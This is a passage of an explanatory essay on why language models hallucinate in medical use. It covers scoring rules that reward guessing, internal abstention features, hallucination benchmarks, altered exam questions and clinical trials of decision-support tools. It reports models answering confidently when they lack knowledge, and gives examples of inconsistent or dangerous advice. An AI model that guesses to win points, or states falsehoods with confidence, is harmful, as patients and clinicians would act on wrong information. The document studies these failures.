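The theorem also doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but its δ is large because it outputs that phrase far more often than documents contain it. δ measures how far a model departs from its training text, not the calibration a doctor needs, so a model could improve on the second while getting much worse at imitating documents.

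### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help in working out another. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for such facts from the singleton rate, which for birthdays is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples about birthdays. If the rate is 20 per cent, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong, provided that people come up as often in the questions as in the training text.

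The argument uses birthdays that appear only once in the training data to estimate how often the model will be asked about birthdays that don't appear at all. The method comes from Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list, should expect about a one in five chance that the next bird will be of a new species. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20 per cent implies that about one question in five will be about someone whose birthday was missing from the training data. Documents about birthdays usually give a date, so a model that imitates them gives a date for these people too, and is right about once in 365 times.

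The full result, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the floor is 18 per cent for 100 million examples and about 8 per cent for one million. For 10,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since a great many documents mention it.

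### What grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". The second claim is that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know" even when p is 1/365.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score of answering is now

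p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k to t/(1 − t). The table shows how this affects a model that is 70 per cent sure.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

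Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions specify how confident a model must be to answer, so that one model can adapt to any threshold. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent, and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy. If each wrong answer lost a point, however, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by never answering.

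These figures show that models with similar accuracy can differ threefold in errors. They are weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucinations, since the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause them. Benchmarks could still plausibly contribute indirectly by encouraging guessing, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning with a checker that rewards only correct answers builds the same incentive into training.

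### Which medical errors a world model could expose

Kalai and colleagues separate errors about arbitrary facts, such as Kalai's birthday, from errors that come from a poor model, such as miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better method was enough because the answer follows from information the model already had, but no method of reasoning would have produced Kalai's birthday.

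Medicine contains both kinds of fact. Trial results are somewhat like birthdays, because researchers run a trial when they can't work out the answer from what they know about the body. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives, and a model built on the physiology of the time would probably have predicted the same.

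| Error | Could knowledge of the body expose it? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong recovery rate from a real trial | No, if the figure is plausible | The trial report |
| An overlooked penicillin allergy | No | The patient's record |
| A potassium level of 4.8 mmol/L instead of 4.0 | No, both are common | The laboratory result |
| A potassium level of 48 mmol/L in a living patient | Yes, it is not survivable | A simple range check |
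| A higher dose because the kidneys that clear the drug are failing | Yes, the drug would build up | A rough causal model of how the body clears drugs |
| The wrong size for a drug interaction | Partly, since the mechanism may give only the direction | The mechanism and a measurement |

To address the first three errors, a model should look something up, which brings the difficulties of retrieval, or admit that it doesn't know. A world model would help most with the last two.

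A world model can also narrow the possible answers to an arbitrary factual question without settling it. Suppose a new drug could come in any of 20 strengths and pharmacology rules out 15 of them. A guess is then right one time in five instead of one in 20, which is much better but still too unreliable for a prescription. The remaining errors are also the hardest to notice, because they are all plausible strengths.

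### Signs of ignorance inside the model

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks a fact. Lindsey and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Texas experiment. Features that lead it to decline a question were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model said which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it made up a sport for Batkin.

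This suggests that some hallucinations arise when a familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline, even though the model lacks the particular fact. The name of a drug that appears in thousands of documents might have this effect when a doctor asks about using it for a rare disease that none of those documents mention, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test that.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an intervention on ten open models at varying strengths. Raising the strength from 1 to 3 lowered the rate of false commitments (answers where the model should have abstained) in all ten, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 38.0 to 14.7 per cent in a small Qwen model and only from 43.3 to 40.9 per cent in a small Gemma model. At a strength of 1,000, the rate in most of the models was back to about its starting level. So the balance between answering and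 abstaining can be adjusted inside the model, at least in these models, but one setting doesn't suit them all.

Other methods look only at the answers. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described semantic entropy in *Nature*. Their software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all give a dose of 5 mg in different words, H is zero. If they split four, three, two and one between four different doses, H is about 1.28, a sign that the model is guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, presents a newer detector for the same problem. It explains that incompatible answers to one question show that the model has no stable belief behind them.

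Such a detector would flag the three dates for Kalai's birthday, but it would miss an error that the model repeats every time. In the HIV study, too, consistent answers were not necessarily correct.

A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Six fairly small models hallucinated 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed. A developer could use this by having the model first check whether a drug or syndrome is real. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their good record came from general caution.

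Maxime Griot and colleagues tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical exam questions in *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (2025). They altered some questions so that none of the listed diagnoses or treatments was right, included others that had no answer, and asked the models for confidence scores. The models scored well on ordinary questions but consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and gave confident answers when the correct option was missing. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The format also makes the test harder, because a model that has seen thousands of exams has learned that one of the options is nearly always right.

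The problem persists in clinical cases. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that models gave the same confidence scores to textbook cases and to patients from settings the models had never been trained on.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

The most widely used test that penalises guessing comes from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions, with the help of an AI agent, on subjects that include health, law and software. The models cannot search for the answers, and the instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

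wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models, at 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent.

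Models have since improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision that removed questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12 per cent of the questions and abstained or was partly correct on about 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent, meaning that when it didn't give a fully correct answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not.

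Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. They must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, or their net scores would have been higher than its 67. If one of them answered half the questions correctly and 2 per cent wrongly, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer was about three times the credit for a right one. In prescribing, the ratio of harm to benefit is often far higher than that. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, came third with 8 per cent, so recognising ignorance does not require great knowledge. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply answer that it has none.

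Progress on hallucination has been less steady than progress on knowledge. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 per cent against 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 per cent against 63.6). Per hundred questions, it gave just under two more correct answers and just under two more wrong ones, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 per cent for Opus 5, because the model answers more often when it is uncertain.

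Names of software packages are arbitrary, like birthdays, and models still invent them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the package names that five recent models mentioned did not exist. The best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. A model can't work out arbitrary facts like these, but they are often very easy to check. A program can look up every package name in a public register within seconds, and a hospital can do the same with drug names.

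### When someone has to decide

A model can avoid every hallucination by never answering, so a low hallucination rate means little without a measure of usefulness. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the general-knowledge questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026). The paper recommends that when a model declines, it should at least explain where to find the answer.

Asking a question is often better still. Lange and colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that pushes models to express doubt and request missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8 per cent to 97 per cent, and raised another model's rate from zero to about 74 per cent. So far the researchers have tested it only on written cases, and in practice the person being asked may be too busy or too ill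 to reply.

The scoring rules above also assume that "I don't know" costs nothing. At a bedside it can cost a good deal, because withholding treatment is a decision too. If abstaining costs c points, answering is better whenever

p > (k − c)/(k + 1)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, the confidence required to answer is 90 per cent when abstaining has no penalty, but only 50 per cent when abstaining has a penalty of four points. The right threshold therefore depends on the patient as well as the question, and a model trained to abstain below one fixed level of confidence will sometimes do harm by not answering.

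Suppose an unconscious patient is bleeding heavily and nobody knows her blood group. Her group is an arbitrary fact that doctors can't work out from physiology without a test, and either guessing or waiting could kill her. They give her group O red cells, which lack the A and B markers that her immune system might attack. They can make this choice without knowing her group because they know what each kind of blood would do to a patient of each group.

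A language model can recite that rule, since every textbook on transfusion contains it. The harder case is a patient with two possible diagnoses, where the treatment for each is dangerous if the other is correct and no guideline covers the combination. A system that only detects its own uncertainty can report that either diagnosis could be right. To recommend what to do in the next hour, it also has to predict what each treatment would do under each diagnosis, which requires a causal model.

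## Medical tests that separate reasoning from pattern matching

Exam results are the usual evidence that language models can diagnose patients and decide how to treat them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got all but 40 right.

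That score records which options the model picked, but not how it picked them. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives an example from a similar set of questions. A football hits a 22-year-old man in the face, and his lips and tongue swell badly. He has no rash and has had similar symptoms before. A doctor can infer that he probably has an inherited shortage of a protein that limits swelling, and that donated plasma will supply it. Llama 3.3 70B favoured adrenaline, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction. But even a model that chose plasma might have remembered the question from its training data, or chosen plasma because exam writers seldom list it unless it is the answer.

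Sim and Chen distinguish the conclusion a model reaches from the logic that led to it, and observe that remarkably few studies of medical models examine the logic. Most of those that try do so indirectly, by altering the questions and measuring how the score changes. The alterations either should make no difference to someone who reasons or should change the correct answer.

### Hiding the choices

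The simplest way to alter a test is to remove the answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 2,576 questions from three medical exam sets, and the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The two models whose scores fell most were versions of MedGemma, which Google trained specially on medical material.

Part of that drop has causes unrelated to reasoning. Recalling an answer is harder than recognising it, for people too. Without the four options, a question may also have several good answers, and the grader accepted only those that matched the official one. Still, doctors are not given four diagnoses to choose from, so the lower figure is arguably more relevant to practice.

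Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorised questions by showing the models only the options and asking them to write the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, closely reconstructed the original 26.8 per cent of the time, though it may have inferred some questions from distinctive options. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not, and this gap was 14.5 points when the options were hidden. But every model answered between 56 and 71 per cent of the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. Memory of particular questions therefore probably explains only a modest part of the scores, although a model can have seen a question without being able to reproduce it.

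### None of the other answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". In one example, the original answer was "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needs no treatment. Someone who has worked this out should reject the remaining options and choose "None of the other answers".

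They altered 100 MedQA questions in this way, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 81 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, from 93 to 84 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and from 96 to 79 per cent for o3-mini. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

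Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning has not changed. That is too strict, because the altered question demands more. To answer the original, a candidate only has to find one option better than the rest. To answer the new version, the candidate has to be sure that each of the others is wrong, and not merely second best. Suppose a candidate can correctly reject any single wrong option 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting all three is then

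0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

so a fall of 20 points or so would not be surprising in someone who reasons fairly well. The 32 questions that did not survive the clinician's check also suggest that "none" is often debatable. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have dropped.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers had trained to reason in writing before answering, had smaller losses. Such models tend to go through the options one at a time, as the altered question requires. So the weakness is not a fixed property of systems trained on text. But the sample is small. DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to six questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

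### Questions that punish habit

People also get stuck in familiar ways of solving a problem, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to provoke this effect in language models. One question mentions an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. In medical texts, that detail very often precedes bleeding in the brain, which is one of the answer options. But the question also states that the patient has no brain, so such a bleed is impossible.

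Other items test whether the reader will act on a laboratory value that is just past the usual cut-off but harmless in context. About half include an option to gather more information, which is sometimes the right choice.

The best models of late 2024 and early 2025 scored about 50 per cent, with DeepSeek-R1 highest at 52, while five doctors averaged 66. Some mistakes were bizarre. In a question about taking the blood pressure of a patient with amputated limbs, OpenAI's o1 proposed a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

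Kim, Podlasek and colleagues suggest that many of these errors reflect the lack of a robust world model, which would enforce physical and logical constraints. The forehead cuff looks like an error of that kind. But the doctors also got a third of the questions wrong, and most of them chose a wrong answer on 20 of the 100. Those mistakes aren't good evidence that the doctors lack a model of the human body. They had two hours, or 72 seconds a question, and probably skimmed some questions and answered others from habit. On nine of the 20 questions that most doctors got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 attempts.

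At the other end, several specialised medical models scored close to zero. Their answers strayed from the question, so for them the test mostly measured whether they could stick to the task. Ignorance of medicine can't explain their scores, because random guessing would have scored much higher.

Later models did much better on the same questions. Merenda and colleagues reran them, along with other tests, on models released up to the middle of 2025:

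| Model | Correct on the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% |
| o3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Random choice | 23% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro thus scored well above the doctors' average, though the comparison is loose because Merenda and colleagues removed the letters from the options and had the models write out the full answer. The questions are also public, so newer models may have trained on them. Written reasoning did not always help, as the open model Qwen3-32B scored 53 per cent with its reasoning mode off and 45 per cent with it on.

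### Recognising a rule and applying it

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. Each of their 40 items gives the model a short clinical text and a statement, and the model must determine whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither. Each item also has two true-or-false probes, which check whether the model has learned the medical fact or rule on which the answer depends.

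In one item, a woman with diabetes and badly failing kidneys takes a full dose of metformin. According to the accompanying statement, the drug will control her blood sugar, lower her risk of heart disease and protect her kidneys. At that level of kidney function, metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so doctors should not prescribe it. The official answer is that the statement contradicts the text. In the matching probe, the model must judge whether it is true that the dose is contraindicated because of that danger.

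Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 92 per cent of the probes correctly but only about 25 per cent of the main items. On items like the metformin one, where the drug, dose and patient are acceptable separately but not together, they scored about 4 per cent. They were also consistent, choosing the same label in 87 per cent of repeated attempts on average.

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to apply it. The taxi network had a good map but handled detours badly, so it is quite plausible that a model can have a representation and fail to use it. But a score of 25 per cent is below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among three labels. A model that scores below chance so consistently may be answering a different question from the one the examiners intended.

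There are signs that this happened. The paper defines a contradiction as a pair of sentences that cannot both be true in any clinically plausible situation. The metformin would probably still lower the woman's blood sugar despite the danger, so a strict reader could answer "neither". For items that infer a drug's effect from a study with no comparison group, the paper's template gives "contradiction" as the correct label, but its discussion gives "neutral". The instructions for the probes tell the model to use established medical knowledge, but those for the main items don't. The probes are also easier because they point out the danger and the model only has to agree.

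Some failures remain after allowing for all this. One "neutral" answer to the metformin item never mentioned the danger to the patient. In another item, a woman has fever, pain in her side and bacteria in her urine, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. Some answers ruled out a urinary infection because the doctor had given a different diagnosis. A model that defers to a mistaken colleague would be little use as a second opinion, even if it could interpret urine cultures correctly.

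### Changing the evidence instead of the format

A better test would keep the format the same and change only the patient. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical, but the second has different key symptoms, which point to a different disease. This design resembles Vafa and colleagues' distinction test.

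GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Among those 54, it found the new diagnosis in the second case in only 16, repeated the old one in 28, and named some other disease in 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely than GPT-5 to repeat the old diagnosis, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, was among the most difficult diseases for the models because its symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu and anxiety.

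An awkward answer format can't explain why a model gets one case of a pair right and the other wrong, so these results are the strongest sign here that models sometimes follow the typical picture of a disease and overlook what distinguishes the patient. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two models on a committee of three, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that the second case pointed to the new disease. The models could therefore often confirm a diagnosis that they failed to reach themselves.

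However, the cases are unusually hard. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the correct disease and its main alternative were almost equally likely in the source data, so some correct answers to the first case were probably lucky. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs of cases and approved 96 per cent, but they could see the intended answers. Nobody measured how often doctors would make the same mistake.

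### From a lower score to a missing world model

Inferring a missing world model from these results assumes that a system with a good model of the body would keep its score when the questions change. The five doctors are a counterexample, and so is the random-walk taxi network, which failed on many detours despite its accurate map. A drop in score is some evidence that the model is missing, because it is more likely in that case. But we would also expect a drop if the system had a model and didn't use it, or if the instructions were misleading.

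Success is ambiguous too. A system trained on thousands of questions with "None of the other answers" as an option could learn when to pick that option without learning any physiology. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78 per cent may reflect better modelling of patients, better reading of the question or earlier exposure to it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Altered questions measure stability under distribution shift, which matters directly. If a hospital learns that a system often keeps its first diagnosis after the decisive symptom has changed, it has a good reason not to let the system diagnose alone, whatever causes the error.

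### A diagnosis traced inside a model

Stronger evidence about internal models requires examining the network itself. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the step from Dallas to Texas, also traced a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one further symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances.

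That question is a good one if she has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention the condition, but the researchers found that features representing it were active between the symptoms and the answer. Features for other possible explanations, such as gallbladder disease, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead produced a question about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better.

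In this case, the model did something like what a doctor does, going from symptoms to a candidate diagnosis and from there to a useful question. No exam score could have shown this, because a model could have given the same answer by learning to associate "pregnant" and "high blood pressure" directly with "visual disturbances".

This result covers only one textbook case in a small model from 2024, and a link between a disease and its symptoms is much less than a causal model of treatment. The trace doesn't show whether the model could predict how a drug would affect this woman. It also doesn't show whether the model would take the same intermediate step for a patient with an unusual mix of symptoms, where relying on familiar patterns is most dangerous.

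Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than tracing its internal activity, but is not a substitute for doing so. Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) note in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* that the procedure described in a model's output can differ substantially from the computation the model performs. Jullien and colleagues' account of the models' shortcuts rests partly on such explanations, so it warrants caution.

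Altered questions and tracing would be more useful together. When a model sticks to its old diagnosis after the symptoms change, its answer alone does not show whether it missed the new symptom, failed to connect it with the right disease, or represented the right disease but still named the familiar one. Researchers could find out by tracing an open model such as MedGemma on paired cases, but only the developer can trace a closed model such as GPT-5.

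## Results when language models are used in patient care

Researchers have also tested language models on real hospital records, with members of the public and in working clinics. None of these systems had a separate world model, so a good result would show that a language model can do that task without one. The language model might still have a world model inside it, which these studies could not rule out because they measured only results.

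### Diagnosis from emergency records

The most favourable evidence comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which *Science* published on 30 April. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and took the text of each record as it stood at three moments. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at each moment. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

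| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | On arrival | After a doctor's first assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two time points but not at admission. On arrival, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician, and at admission for two more.

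This result is some evidence against the worry that models do well only on tidy exam questions. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stresses in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that o1 coped with the messy data of a real emergency department. But o1 worked from text that nurses and doctors had written after seeing the patient, and it missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases when given the information available on arrival.

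Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs treatment first, who can go home and what to do immediately. No one acted on o1's lists, so the study does not show whether they would have helped anyone. The study came closest to measuring the worst errors in a separate test on 18 teaching cases, where the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each list. The preview version of o1 included a median of 92 per cent, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors.

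The paper also cites an earlier experiment on six written cases, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores, although the model did much better alone. The median score was 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone, 76 for physicians with access to it, and 74 for physicians without it.

### When the public asks for advice

The loss can be much larger when the user has no medical training. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The patients were played by 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama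 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home.

When given the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group, who had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using one. The models alone chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

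In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. Of the gap of about 60 percentage points between the models and their users, roughly 26 points arose before the model had named a relevant condition and 34 afterwards. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right, compared with 39 per cent of the users' final answers, so users could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

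The models also made mistakes of their own, including inconsistent advice that could be fatal. When two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, so a developer who tested a medical chatbot only on them would have seen little more than half of the loss in accuracy. The simulated patients' results in each scenario also did not predict how well people did. However, the human participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

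Language models sometimes give wrong advice even when no user is involved. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a product for the public. In over half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did better when the case included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results.

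### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built GPT-4o into its electronic records as a tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma. The tool checks the clinician's notes as they type and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red warning pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but may then ignore it.

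Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In relative terms, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Roughly 49 per cent of their visits had a treatment error, compared with roughly 57 per cent for clinicians without the tool.

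The benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, which could have been chance. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as clinicians who never saw the warnings. Penda kept GPT-4o as the underlying model but made the software faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how their record compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved warnings then fell to 20 per cent of visits, and the 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period.

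Several limitations make the size of the effect uncertain. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors on the panel agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. They also judged written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. Eight days after their visits, 3.8 per cent of patients in the tool group and 4.3 per cent of the others reported not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 40 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call.

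### Whether the patients did better

A second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which by then used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

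Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). But the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic saw 23 per cent of the patients in the tool group and 9 per cent of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

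In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. Several things could explain why patients' outcomes did not clearly improve as well. About 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Penda's clinics also already had regular audits and feedback.

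Expert reviewers also examined 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. When the tool issued a red warning, problems with the clinician's response were therefore much more common than problems with the advice. This sample can't show how often the tool failed to warn when it should have.

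### Doctors who had seen the patient

Reviewers who read only the notes cannot know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

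The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of encounters. However, in the 450 cases with properly randomised ratings, the physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38 to 36 per cent, but the number of tests with little clinical use rose.

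Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients from the written notes. They found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision, while the physicians who had met these patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not significant. These figures do not represent the whole sample, because the researchers chose patients whose plans the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or as much changed by the revision. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, for which the academic doctors valued the extra treatment the model had recommended. The on-site physicians may have known less about the long-term risks, or they may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

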